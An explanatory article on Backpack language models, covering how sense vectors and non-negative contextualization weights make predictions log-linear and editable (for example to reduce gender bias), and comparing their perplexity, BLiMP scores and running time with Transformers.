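# Backpack language models and their non-contextual sense vectors

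## What problem were Backpack models built to solve?

A Backpack is a neural language model that makes each prediction by adding up separate parts, which a person can inspect and change one at a time. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed it with repairs such as removing gender bias in mind. A language model given the words "The CEO believes that" assigns "he" a higher probability than "she", but "she" becomes more likely than "he" when "nurse" replaces "CEO". Because only that word has changed, Hewitt and colleagues intuitively locate the bias in the word "CEO".

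Ideally, a single correction to "CEO" would hold wherever the word appears, because it can appear in too many sentences to correct one by one. The correction would also preserve the effect of the rest of the sentence. If an earlier clause has named the CEO as Mary, "she" should still be the more likely pronoun. Hewitt and colleagues call such a change "non-contextual", meaning that it depends only on the word itself and not on the text around it. Whether such a change is possible depends on how the model gets from words to predictions.

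### Next-token prediction

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, called the prefix. In their example, a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To write text, the program picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The same process produces the association between "CEO" and "he". Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on sentences in which professors are mostly "he" may learn to link professors only with male pronouns.

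The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The 2023 Backpacks use the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages are often split into more pieces; Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. This matters for a method that is meant to fix a word by changing something attached to a token, because a word split into three tokens has no single place to make the change.

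A neural network computes with numbers, so the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often 768 or 1,024 entries long. Training sets these numbers, and tokens used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The vector for "sweet" is close to those for "honey" and "candy", and further from the one for "fried". The network then computes one final vector from the embeddings of the whole prefix. To score each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies this vector entry by entry with the token's output embedding and adds up the products. This score is called a logit. Many models, including Backpacks, use the same table of embeddings for input and output.

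Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If only three tokens were possible, and "he" had a logit of 3, "she" 2 and "they" 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the logit of "he" fell by 1, "he" and "she" would tie at about 42 per cent each. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, not on the other tokens' logits. So if we know how much an edit adds to each logit, we can calculate how it changes the odds of "he" against "she".

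At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on text held back from training, so lower is better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one in twenty every time would have a perplexity of 20.

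### Word2vec

An older kind of model already allowed the repair that Hewitt and colleagues wanted. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the method now known as word2vec. Neural language models of the time passed word vectors through a "hidden layer" of non-linear computation before predicting a word. That layer accounted for most of the computation, so Mikolov and colleagues removed it. They accepted that the simpler models might represent the data less precisely, but hoped that training on far more text would make up for it.

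One of the two word2vec models, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, then predicts the missing word from that average. The other, Skip-gram, does the reverse and predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself. With either model, each word ends up with exactly one vector, which is the same in every sentence.

Arithmetic on those vectors could reveal relationships between words, though not reliably. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". The same arithmetic on "biggest", "big" and "small" can lead to "smallest". Mikolov and colleagues wrote nearly 20,000 questions of this type and accepted only exact matches, so even a synonym counted as a mistake. With vectors trained on the same 320 million words, CBOW correctly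 answered 64 per cent of the grammatical questions and 24 per cent of the questions about meaning, while Skip-gram correctly answered 59 and 55 per cent.

The vectors were also easy to edit, for a reason that carries over to the Backpack. In CBOW as Hewitt and colleagues write it, with an ordinary softmax at the end, the logits are a linear function of the average of the eight context words' vectors. Each word supplies one eighth of that average. Adding a correction to the vector for "CEO" therefore changes each logit by one eighth of an amount fixed for that logit, whatever the other seven words are.

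But CBOW is a poor model of language. An average ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same result. In a follow-up paper from the same group, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) described this "indifference to word order" as an inherent limitation. They also noted that word vectors have trouble with idioms, since the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" don't combine to mean an airline. An even average also gives "the" as much weight as "CEO". And CBOW predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, which is easier than predicting the next word from only the words before it. Hewitt and colleagues did not expect any model that adds up independent contributions to be good enough for language unless the weights in the sum could change with the context. They had not tested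 this across such models, but few people familiar with bag-of-words models would doubt it.

### Transformers

The field then returned to non-linear computation and used much more of it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models. It consists of a stack of layers, each of which performs two operations on the vectors it receives.

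The first operation is attention, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines as computing weighted sums of "value" vectors, one for each position in the text. Each weight depends on how well a "query" vector at the position computing the sum matches a "key" vector at the position being weighted, with better matches giving larger weights. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the end of "The CEO believes that", for example, attention can give a large weight to "CEO" and a small one to "The". This is still a weighted sum, as in CBOW, but the weights are uneven and depend on the text.

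The second operation is a small feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of numbers, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second table. In the original Transformer, this expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrinks it back to 512. Replacing negatives with zero makes the operation non-linear, which is much of the reason the effects of edits are hard to predict.

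Suppose that someone corrects the embedding of "CEO" and that the correction raises one of those intermediate numbers by 1. If the number was 2, it becomes 3, and the next step receives the full change. If it was −3, it becomes −2, and the change has no effect because the network turns both numbers into zero. The result depends on the other words in the sentence, because attention has already mixed information from them into that number. The correction also reaches the queries and keys of this layer and later ones, so it changes how much weight "CEO" and its neighbours receive. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve such layers. An edit that makes "he" and "she" equally likely after "The CEO believes that" may do little after "My CEO said", or may change something unrelated.

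Hewitt and colleagues describe the Transformer's internal vectors as "monolithic functions of their input", and argue that almost any intervention on them has complicated effects that vary with context. Other researchers had already been editing Transformers, and edits can work, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that an edit tested on a few dozen sentences will behave the same way in the next one. When Hewitt and colleagues removed an estimated gender direction from the embeddings of profession words in a small Transformer, its bias barely changed.

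### The proposal

Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford University presented their alternative, the Backpack, at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A Backpack holds several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, for each token. A Transformer processes the prefix and computes a non-negative weight for every sense vector of every token in it. The model then turns the weighted sum of these vectors directly into logits.

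The design keeps word2vec's last step and gives the Transformer a narrower job. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), an early follow-up, compares each sense vector to a specialised word2vec vector, and the kinship is exact: CBOW is a Backpack with one sense vector per word and equal weights for all of them. The name records the same ancestry. Researchers call a model that ignores order a bag of words, and a backpack, as Hewitt and colleagues explain, is like a bag but more orderly. Its contents are still fixed vectors that the model adds together, while the weights depend on the order of the words. (The word "sense" misleads a little. Sense vectors do not correspond to dictionary senses; one for "science" favours "fiction" as the next word, and another favours "experiments".)

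In the CEO example, one of the word's sense vectors might raise the logit of "he". Halving that vector halves its contribution after every prefix that contains "CEO". The size of the effect still varies, because the Transformer may give that sense vector a large weight in one sentence and almost none in another, but the direction stays the same because no weight is negative. The edit also leaves the weights for a given prefix unchanged, because the Transformer computes them from the tokens' ordinary embeddings, which the edit doesn't change. Editing a sense vector therefore avoids both of the ways context could scramble an edit in an ordinary Transformer.

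A Backpack is larger than a Transformer that predicts text about equally well. The biggest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained has 170 million parameters, the individual numbers set during training. A Transformer with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, computes the weights on the sense vectors, and almost all of the other 46 million parameters go to the sense vectors themselves. On held-out web text, this Backpack has about the same perplexity as the 124-million-parameter Transformer alone. Adding over a third more parameters therefore leaves prediction about the same by that measure, but it provides a set of parts whose effect on the output is known. Both models are small by present standards; Jurafsky and Martin cite Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

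The architecture guarantees only that we know how a sense vector affects the logits once its weight is set. A Transformer as opaque as any other computes that weight, so the guarantee doesn't explain why the vector got it. A given sense vector also may not mean anything to a person. Training might have spread the link between "CEO" and "he" across all of the sense vectors for "CEO" and mixed it with links that nobody wants to lose. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

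## How does a Backpack turn sense vectors into a prediction?

The largest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained has 16 sense vectors for each of its 50,257 tokens, and each vector is a list of 768 numbers. For a prefix of ten tokens, the model combines 160 sense vectors. In the equations, k is the number of sense vectors per token, d is the length of a vector, and E is the table of embeddings, with one column per token.

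### The sense vectors

A small neural network computes a token's sense vectors from its embedding:

C(x) = FF(Ex)

Here x is the token, Ex is its embedding, and FF is a feed-forward network like the ones inside a Transformer. The network takes in d numbers and returns k × d, which the model cuts into k vectors, C(x)_1 to C(x)_k. In the 170-million-parameter model, the network has two stages. The first normalises the embedding (rescales its numbers to a standard average and spread), expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back to 768. The second expands the result to 3,072 numbers and then to 12,288, which makes 16 vectors of 768. Hewitt and colleagues say they included one of the normalisation steps by accident because of the code they built on.

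The network is non-linear, but its only input is a single token, so "nurse" gets the same 16 vectors in every text. After training, someone could run the network once for each token and replace it with a table of the results.

Training such a table directly would take far more parameters. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* that 16 vectors for each of 50,257 tokens makes 804,112 vectors, which at 768 numbers each would need about 620 million parameters. That is five times the size of the Transformer that computes the weights. The shared network needs only 46 million, about 38 million of them in its last step, which turns 3,072 numbers into 12,288.

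All tokens share the network, so the same parameters produce sense vector 10 of "nurse" and sense vector 10 of "developer" from different embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be why a sense index tends to play a similar role across tokens.

Retraining the shared network to fix "nurse" would also change the sense vectors of other tokens. Changing the embedding of "nurse" would have side effects too, because the model uses that embedding to compute the sense vectors, to compute the weights, and to score "nurse" as a possible next token. An editor has to leave the network and the embedding unchanged and override the finished sense vector, so Hewitt, Chen and colleagues store a separate correction for each sense vector they change.

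### The contextualization weights

The weights come from a Transformer that processes the embeddings of the whole prefix:

h_1, …, h_n = Transformer(Ex_1, …, Ex_n)

This gives one vector h_i for each position i, computed from the tokens up to and including that position. An ordinary language model would use the last of these vectors to score the next token. A Backpack passes them to one more layer, which matches queries against keys. For each sense index ℓ, the layer computes a query from the vector at the current position i and a key from the vector at each position j up to i. It multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the products to get a match score s_ℓij, and applies softmax:

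s_ℓij = (Q_ℓ h_i) · (K_ℓ h_j)

α_ℓij = exp(s_ℓij) / Σ_m exp(s_ℓim), with m running from 1 to i

Q_ℓ and K_ℓ are tables of trained numbers, and each sense index has its own pair. In the 170-million-parameter model, each table reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 48. The two tables are used to compute the contextualization weight α_ℓij, which sets how much sense ℓ of the token at position j counts in the prediction made at position i.

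The weights so far are those of ordinary attention, but a Backpack uses them to add up sense vectors, each of which holds information from only one token. An attention layer deep inside a Transformer would instead add up value vectors computed from the h_j, which already mix information from many tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues apply softmax separately for each sense index, across the positions in the prefix. The weights for each sense index are therefore between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A larger weight on sense 1 of "nurse" leaves less for sense 1 of "the", but not for sense 2 of "nurse".

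The model also can't switch off a sense index, because the weights for that index have to add up to one over the prefix. If none of the sense 1 vectors would help the prediction, the best the Transformer can do is give most of the weight to a token whose sense 1 vector barely affects the logits. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the prefix is a single token, each sense has only one weight, so the output is fixed.

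The general definition of a Backpack requires only that the weights be a non-negative function of the sequence. Hewitt and colleagues mention two other kinds of network that could replace the Transformer, but all published Backpacks use a Transformer.

### From the sum to the logits

The model multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds up the results:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ, with j running from 1 to i and ℓ from 1 to k

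The total, o_i, is a single list of 768 numbers, just like the final vector of an ordinary Transformer. The model scores it against the embedding of every token and applies softmax:

p(next token | x_1, …, x_i) = softmax(Eᵀo_i)

Eᵀo_i is the list of logits. Since o_i is a sum, the model would get the same logits by scoring each sense vector separately and adding up the scores afterwards:

Eᵀo_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij EᵀC(x_j)_ℓ

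The last part, EᵀC(x_j)_ℓ, is a list of 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token. It depends only on the token x_j and the sense index ℓ. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* treats this list as the sense's meaning, or use, and the weight as the sense's importance. Context affects only the importance. Hewitt and colleagues call predictions of this form log-linear because the logits (log probabilities, up to a constant) are a weighted sum of separate contributions.

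For this to work, nothing non-linear can come between the sum and the logits. GPT-2 normalises its final vector before scoring it, but a Backpack can't do the same to o_i, because the amount of rescaling would depend on every sense vector in the sum. Omitting normalisation makes training less stable. In the Chinese Backpacks, a batch of low-quality text could change the sense vectors so much that training broke down.

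### A worked example

The following illustration is invented. Suppose that only three words can come next, "he", "she" and "walked", that each token has two sense vectors, and that the prefix is "the nurse". The scores and weights are made up:

| | "he" | "she" | "walked" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", sense 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "nurse", sense 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "the", sense 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
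| "nurse", sense 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Logit | −0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | |
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.35 | |

The weights for each sense add up to one. To get the logit of "she", we multiply each score in its column by the weight in the same row and add the results: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Softmax then makes "she" about nine and a half times as likely as "he".

All of that gap comes from sense 1 of "nurse", since the other three rows give "he" and "she" equal scores. Suppose someone deletes this sense vector by setting it to zero. The weights stay the same, so the 0.75 now multiplies a row of zeros rather than shifting to "the". The logits become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, making "he" and "she" equally likely. Halving the sense vector instead would leave "she" about three times as likely as "he".

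The deletion also raised the probability of "walked" from 0.35 to 0.58, although its logit stayed at 1.5, because probabilities must add up to one and "she" lost more probability than "he" gained.

### What the architecture guarantees

Every sense vector has one fixed pattern of scores. After any prefix that contains its token, it adds this pattern to the logits, multiplied by a non-negative weight. The pattern for "nurse", sense 1 is (−1, 2, 0). With a weight of 0.75 it adds (−0.75, 1.5, 0), and after another prefix, with a weight of 0.1, it would add (−0.1, 0.2, 0). The weight changes how strongly the sense favours "she" over "he", but cannot make it favour "he". If "nurse" occurs twice in the prefix, the weights of the two occurrences add up and the pattern stays the same.

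This makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate. If an editor replaces the sense vector C with C′, the logits change by α Eᵀ(C′ − C), where α is the same weight as before the edit. In the example, deleting sense 1 of "nurse" divides the odds of "she" against "he" by exp(3α), which is about 9.5 when α is 0.75 and 1.35 when α is 0.1. The edit doesn't change predictions after prefixes without "nurse".

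Skianis and colleagues tested this on Backpacks they had trained. At 300 positions in held-out text, they found the ten sense vectors that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. They removed each vector in turn and compared the change in the logit with the contribution they had calculated beforehand. The two agreed to about one part in a million. This follows from the algebra, so the test mostly checks the code. A more useful test was the same one on a version with a small non-linear network between the sum and the logits, where the calculated contributions had a median error of 48 per cent.

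The sense vectors' contributions are exact because the logits are a linear function of those vectors. This would be true however the model computed the weights, even if some were negative. The contributions always point in the same direction because the weights are non-negative. Skianis and colleagues show that a model can have one of these properties without the other.

Skianis and colleagues built a variant in which every sense index received positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others. The contributions were still exact, but a negative weight reverses a sense's effect on the prediction. Deleting a sense vector that favours "she" could therefore make "she" more likely after some prefixes. Skianis and colleagues found no negative weights in the Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues released, so it doesn't have this problem.

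### What it does not guarantee

The architecture doesn't fix the size of the weight. Other tokens in the prefix may also favour "she" through their own sense vectors, and editing "nurse" doesn't change those vectors. "He" and "she" had equal scores in the worked example only because the invented scores for the other sense vectors were the same for both words.

Even when we know the weight, the change in a logit doesn't determine the change in a probability. If "walked" had a logit of 10 instead of 1.5, deleting sense 1 of "nurse" would still make "he" and "she" equally likely, but the probability of "she" would fall only from about 0.0003 to 0.00007.

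The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. If an edit leads the model to write "he" instead of "she", the prefix for later predictions changes and the Transformer computes new weights for it, so nobody can work out by hand what the edit will do to a whole paragraph.

A sense vector's fixed pattern of scores may also encode several things at once. In the trained model, sense 10 of "nurse" gives "She" a score of 11.6 and "himself" a score of −13.4, so it encodes a gender stereotype. It also gives "professional" a score of 12.2, so deleting the vector to weaken "She" will weaken "professional" too. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a sense vector scores every token in the vocabulary, so a list of its highest-scoring words shows only a small part of what it can do.

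The 2023 Backpacks can take in up to 512 tokens, so a single prediction can combine up to 8,192 weighted sense vectors. A complete list of these vectors would be exact, but it wouldn't be much use to a person unless a few of them dominated.

There is some evidence that a few large contributions often dominate a prediction. In a Backpack with about 70 million parameters, Skianis and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions together, and the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of about 33. Removing ten contributions at random lowered it by about 1 per cent. But *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* reports a case with no dominant contribution. Given the first three characters of the four-character idiom "drawing legs on a snake", the model correctly predicted the fourth. None of the sense vectors gave that character an especially high score, and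 no single sense index was enough to predict it, so the prediction depended on the sum.

The guarantee also leaves the weights themselves unexplained.

A word can affect a prediction without contributing much to the sum, because it can change the weights on other words' sense vectors. In the prefix "The CEO, Mary, said that", "Mary" might make "she" more likely through its own sense vectors, and its contributions would then show this. But "Mary" might instead lead the Transformer to reduce the weight on a sense vector of "CEO" that favours "he", and the change would then appear under "CEO". Hewitt and colleagues expect negation to work in a similar way, with the Transformer recognising it and adjusting the weights. We can therefore use the contributions to work out the effect of deleting a sense vector from the model, but not the effect of deleting a word from the text, since that could change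 every weight.

### How Backpacks relate to other models

In the Backpack equations, the word2vec model CBOW has k = 1 and gives the vector v_x of each of its n context words a weight of 1/n:

o = Σ_j (1/n) v_xj

The general definition of a Backpack doesn't require the output to be the next token, so it covers CBOW, which predicts a missing word. CBOW's guarantee is stronger than a Backpack language model's because its weights are fixed, so we know the size of each contribution to the logits as well as its direction.

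CBOW also belongs to a family that statisticians call generalized additive models. Such a model passes each input through a function of its own, adds up the results, and applies one fixed function Φ, such as softmax, to the total:

f(x_1, …, x_n) = Φ(r_1(x_1) + … + r_n(x_n))

In a model of this type, changing one input can't alter what another input adds to the total. Hewitt and colleagues explain that a Backpack language model differs because each weight depends on all the tokens in the prefix. Replacing "the" with "my" could change how much "nurse" adds to the logit of "she", but not whether "nurse" raises or lowers the odds of "she" over "he".

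A single layer of self-attention is a Backpack too. Attention layers usually have several "heads", each with its own weights and its own tables for computing values. Head ℓ multiplies the embedding of the token at position j by a value table V_ℓ and then by an output table O_ℓ, and the layer adds up the results:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij O_ℓ V_ℓ x_j

Here x_j is the token's embedding. O_ℓ V_ℓ x_j depends only on the token, so it is a sense vector, and each head has one. The weights come from a softmax, so they are non-negative. Skianis and colleagues rebuilt the output of an attention layer in a trained Transformer from such sense vectors, and the result matched the original output to within two parts in ten million.

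A whole Transformer isn't a Backpack, because it has feed-forward networks between its attention layers. Suppose "the" adds 2 to a number inside the first of these networks and "nurse" adds −3. The network replaces the total, −1, with zero. On its own, "the" would have produced 2 and "nurse" would have produced zero, so the output isn't the sum of the two separate results. The next attention layer computes its values from outputs like this one, and those values no longer belong to single tokens. When Skianis and colleagues tried to rebuild a Transformer's final output from its attention heads alone, the relative error was 0.85, so most of the output was missing.

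Whether a model counts as a Backpack depends on the order of its operations. Hewitt and colleagues exclude deep averaging networks, a 2015 design for classifying text, because these average word vectors as CBOW does but then pass the average through non-linear layers. It is also hard to convert a trained Transformer into a Backpack. When Cruz and Aji (2026) converted one with 360 million parameters in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, it became much worse at predicting text.

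## How well do Backpacks predict text, and at what cost?

A Backpack can only add up fixed vectors, so it might predict text worse than a Transformer, which has no such restriction. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks from scratch in 2023, along with three Transformers for comparison.

### The 2023 models

The Micro, Mini and Small Transformers had 30, 70 and 124 million parameters and 6, 8 and 12 layers, respectively. Each Backpack used one of these designs as its contextualization network and added 16 sense vectors per token, bringing the totals to 40, 100 and 170 million parameters.

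Hewitt and colleagues trained all six models on OpenWebText, a public approximation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, split into sequences of 512. That comes to about 52 billion tokens, or roughly five passes through OpenWebText. They kept the default settings of an existing codebase and did not search for settings that might have suited Backpacks better.

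They then tested the models in four ways. Perplexity on held-out OpenWebText measures how well a model predicts the kind of text it trained on, and perplexity on Wikitext measures how well it predicts Wikipedia articles. LAMBADA tests the use of distant context by having the model predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without the earlier sentences. BLiMP tests grammar.

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
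|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 110 | 24.7 | 75.6 |
| Transformer Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 201 | 21.3 | 77.8 |
| Backpack Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 76.2 |
| Transformer Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 80.4 |
| Backpack Small | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 76.3 |
| Transformer Small | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 81.9 |

The two Small models performed almost equally on OpenWebText. On Wikitext and LAMBADA, the Backpack did better at every size, so it still predicted well on text unlike its training data.

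The Backpacks' lead on OpenWebText shrank as the models grew, from 2.9 points of perplexity to 1.0 and then 0.1. Their advantage in parameters over the corresponding Transformers did not shrink in the same way; it was about 33, 43 and 37 per cent. If the lead kept shrinking, a larger Transformer would overtake the Backpack built around it, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The deficit in grammar

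Each item in BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The girls blamed themselves" and "The girls blamed herself". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) explains that a model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Guessing would therefore score 50 per cent.

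The items cover 12 areas of English grammar and meaning. *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024) gives as examples anaphor agreement, as in the pair above, and filler-gap constructions, in which a word like "what" stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence. "I know what the boy dropped" is acceptable, but "I know what the boy dropped the cup" is not. *From Babble to Words* (2024) counts 67 subtasks.

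The Backpacks scored lower on grammar than the Transformers at all three sizes, by 2.2, 4.2 and 5.6 percentage points. The Small Backpack got about 24% of the pairs wrong, against 18% for the Small Transformer. The Transformers improved by about four points between Micro and Small, while the Backpacks improved by less than one. As a result, the Small Backpack, with 170 million parameters, scored lower than the Micro Transformer, with 30 million, although it was far better at predicting web text.

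A model can have good perplexity and still be weak at grammar. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and many tokens are easy or hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with grammar, so a model can make up for some agreement mistakes by predicting topics and names better. It can't do this on BLiMP, because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words.

Hewitt and colleagues call the mixed results curious and don't explain them. *BLiMP* (2019) presents its benchmark as a way to study particular grammatical phenomena as well as overall ability, but Hewitt and colleagues report only the overall score. From that score alone, we can't tell whether Backpacks are slightly worse at everything or fail on a few constructions that a weighted sum handles badly.

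The benchmark's sentences were generated from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticises many of them as implausible in meaning and too similar in structure. These flaws can't explain the gap by themselves, since both kinds of model scored the same sentences. But they could widen it if Backpacks rely more than Transformers on associations between words, which help little in a sentence that makes no sense. This is only a guess, and a test on natural sentences would be a better guide.

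A later experiment by Skianis and colleagues is weak evidence of a real deficit. They trained simple classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from a model's final vectors. The classifiers were right 84.4 and 85.5 per cent of the time with Backpacks of 70 and 350 million parameters, and 85.9 and 86.9 per cent of the time with Transformers of the same sizes. But the smaller Backpack was further behind on a test of sentence similarity, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.37 against the Transformer's 0.49, so these results don't show that the problem is specific to grammar.

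### Does a Backpack match a Transformer?

Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack matches the loss of a 124-million-parameter Transformer, but it may not predict as well as a Transformer of its own size. It contains the same 124-million-parameter Transformer plus 46 million other parameters. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and call the extra parameters a tax, but they did not train a 170-million-parameter Transformer to measure how large the tax is.

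They also trained each Small model only once, because they lacked the computing power for more runs. Training begins from random numbers, so two runs of the same design end with slightly different perplexities. When Skianis and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter Backpack three times, the standard deviation of its perplexity was 0.13. The gap of 0.1 between the two Small models in 2023 could easily reverse in a second run. Chance is a less likely explanation for the BLiMP gap, which appeared at every size.

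Skianis and colleagues also compared Backpacks and Transformers with equal numbers of parameters. Judged by perplexity, the Backpacks clearly predicted text worse. With about 70 million parameters each, trained on Wikipedia articles, the Backpack had a perplexity of 24.6 and the Transformer 21.1, which makes the Backpack's 17 per cent higher. With about 350 million each, trained on OpenWebText, the Backpack had 20.5 and the Transformer 18.0, a gap of 14 per cent.

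Much of the difference comes from depth. The sense vectors take up parameters that a Transformer can use for more layers, so the 70-million-parameter Backpack had 8 layers and the Transformer had 14. Skianis and colleagues also trained an 8-layer Transformer with 51 million parameters, and its perplexity was 23.4. Going from 14 layers to 8 therefore raised the Transformer's perplexity by 2.3 points, about two thirds of the 3.5-point gap between the Backpack and the 14-layer Transformer.

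The other third is harder to reconcile with the 2023 results. The Backpack had the same number of layers as the 51-million-parameter Transformer and 19 million more parameters, yet its perplexity was 1.2 points higher. In 2023, the Mini Backpack, which also had 8 layers, had a perplexity 1.0 point lower than its Transformer's.

The length of training may explain some of this. Hewitt and colleagues found that Backpacks take longer to converge, so a short run puts them at a disadvantage. Given their batch size, Skianis and colleagues trained their 70-million-parameter models on about 1.3 billion tokens, a fortieth of the number used for the 2023 models.

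They also trained their larger models on less text, 13.1 billion tokens. They measured a perplexity of 23.8 for their 170-million-parameter Backpack and 19.6 for the one Hewitt and colleagues released, which had trained on four times as much text. Other training settings also differed, so the amount of text may not explain the whole improvement. Still, longer training might close some of the gap at 350 million parameters. Neither group trained a Backpack and a Transformer of equal total size on 52 billion tokens, which would be the most direct test.

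Allowing negative weights brings the Backpack's perplexity closer to the Transformer's, but a sense vector is then no longer guaranteed to push predictions in the same direction in every context. With 70 million parameters, this variant reached a perplexity of 23.5, which closes 31 per cent of the gap between the standard Backpack and the Transformer. With 350 million, it reached 20.0, which closes 21 per cent.

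### Running time

A Backpack takes about 1.4 times as long to run as the Transformer inside it. Hewitt and colleagues timed each model on an Nvidia A100 GPU, averaging 100 runs on 32 sequences of 512 tokens each. The Small Backpack took 0.36 seconds per run and the Small Transformer took 0.26. The Mini Backpack and Transformer took 0.21 and 0.15 seconds, and the Micro versions took 0.093 and 0.065.

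All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the Backpacks also used more computing time to reach the 2023 results. Given equal computing time, the Transformers would have trained for more steps, although Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that this makes little difference for models this small.

The extra time goes to computing and summing the sense vectors. An attention layer in the Small Transformer divides 768 numbers per token among its 12 heads, whereas the Backpack's last step sums 16 vectors of 768 numbers each per token, or 12,288 numbers. Skianis and colleagues found that the speed of this step depends more on how fast the GPU moves data in and out of memory than on how fast it calculates.

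The slowdown is much smaller when the two models have the same number of parameters, because the Transformer then has additional layers to run. Skianis and colleagues found that the Backpack trained 7 per cent slower at 70 million parameters and 4 per cent slower at 350 million. The main drawback of a Backpack is therefore worse prediction when it is compared with a Transformer of equal size, and greater size and time when it is compared with its own contextualization network.

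A trained Backpack can save some computation by looking up its sense vectors in a table. The table is large, but Hewitt and colleagues note that only the vectors for tokens in the current text need to be on the GPU. The model still has to run the Transformer and compute the weighted sum every time.

### How many sense vectors does a token need?

Hewitt and colleagues also varied k, the number of sense vectors per token. They trained four Backpacks for 50,000 steps instead of 100,000, using the Mini design for the contextualization network. These models had a smaller sense network than the main ones, so the version with 16 sense vectors has only 80.5 million parameters.

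| Sense vectors per token (k) | Total parameters | Parameters outside the contextualization network | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 1.6M | 38.5 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 2.9M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 7.8M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 27.5M | 24.0 |

One sense vector per token is clearly too few. With k = 1, the Backpack did worse than the Micro Transformer, which had less than half as many parameters, though the Transformer had trained for twice as long. Going from one sense vector to four lowered perplexity by 9.2 points and added only 1.3 million parameters, an increase of less than 2 per cent, which is too small to plausibly explain the improvement.

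The benefit of going from 16 to 64 sense vectors is less certain. Perplexity fell by 2.0 points, but the model also grew by about a quarter, or almost 20 million parameters. If Backpacks gained as much from additional parameters as the main experiment's Transformers did between Mini and Small, that growth alone would be enough to lower perplexity from 26 to roughly 24. Training a 100-million-parameter Backpack with k = 16 for the same 50,000 steps would have helped to separate the two effects. The Mini Backpack in the main experiment has that size and k, and a perplexity of 23.5, but it trained for twice as long.

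Raising k also changes two things at once. A Backpack with four sense vectors per token has more vectors to add up, and it distributes weight over the prefix in four separate ways. With k = 1, the model uses a single distribution for everything it needs from the text so far. The experiment doesn't show which change matters more.

Skianis and colleagues found the same pattern on Wikipedia articles. Their Backpacks with 4, 16 and 64 sense vectors had perplexities of 34.6, 30.4 and 28.0 after 8,000 steps. More sense vectors seem to help, but they slow the final sum and give anyone who wants to inspect or edit a word more vectors to check. Hewitt and colleagues used 16 in their main models.

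### Larger Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues could not train a Backpack larger than 170 million parameters. They listed this as a limitation and said it was fundamentally uncertain whether Backpacks would remain a viable alternative to Transformers at larger scales.

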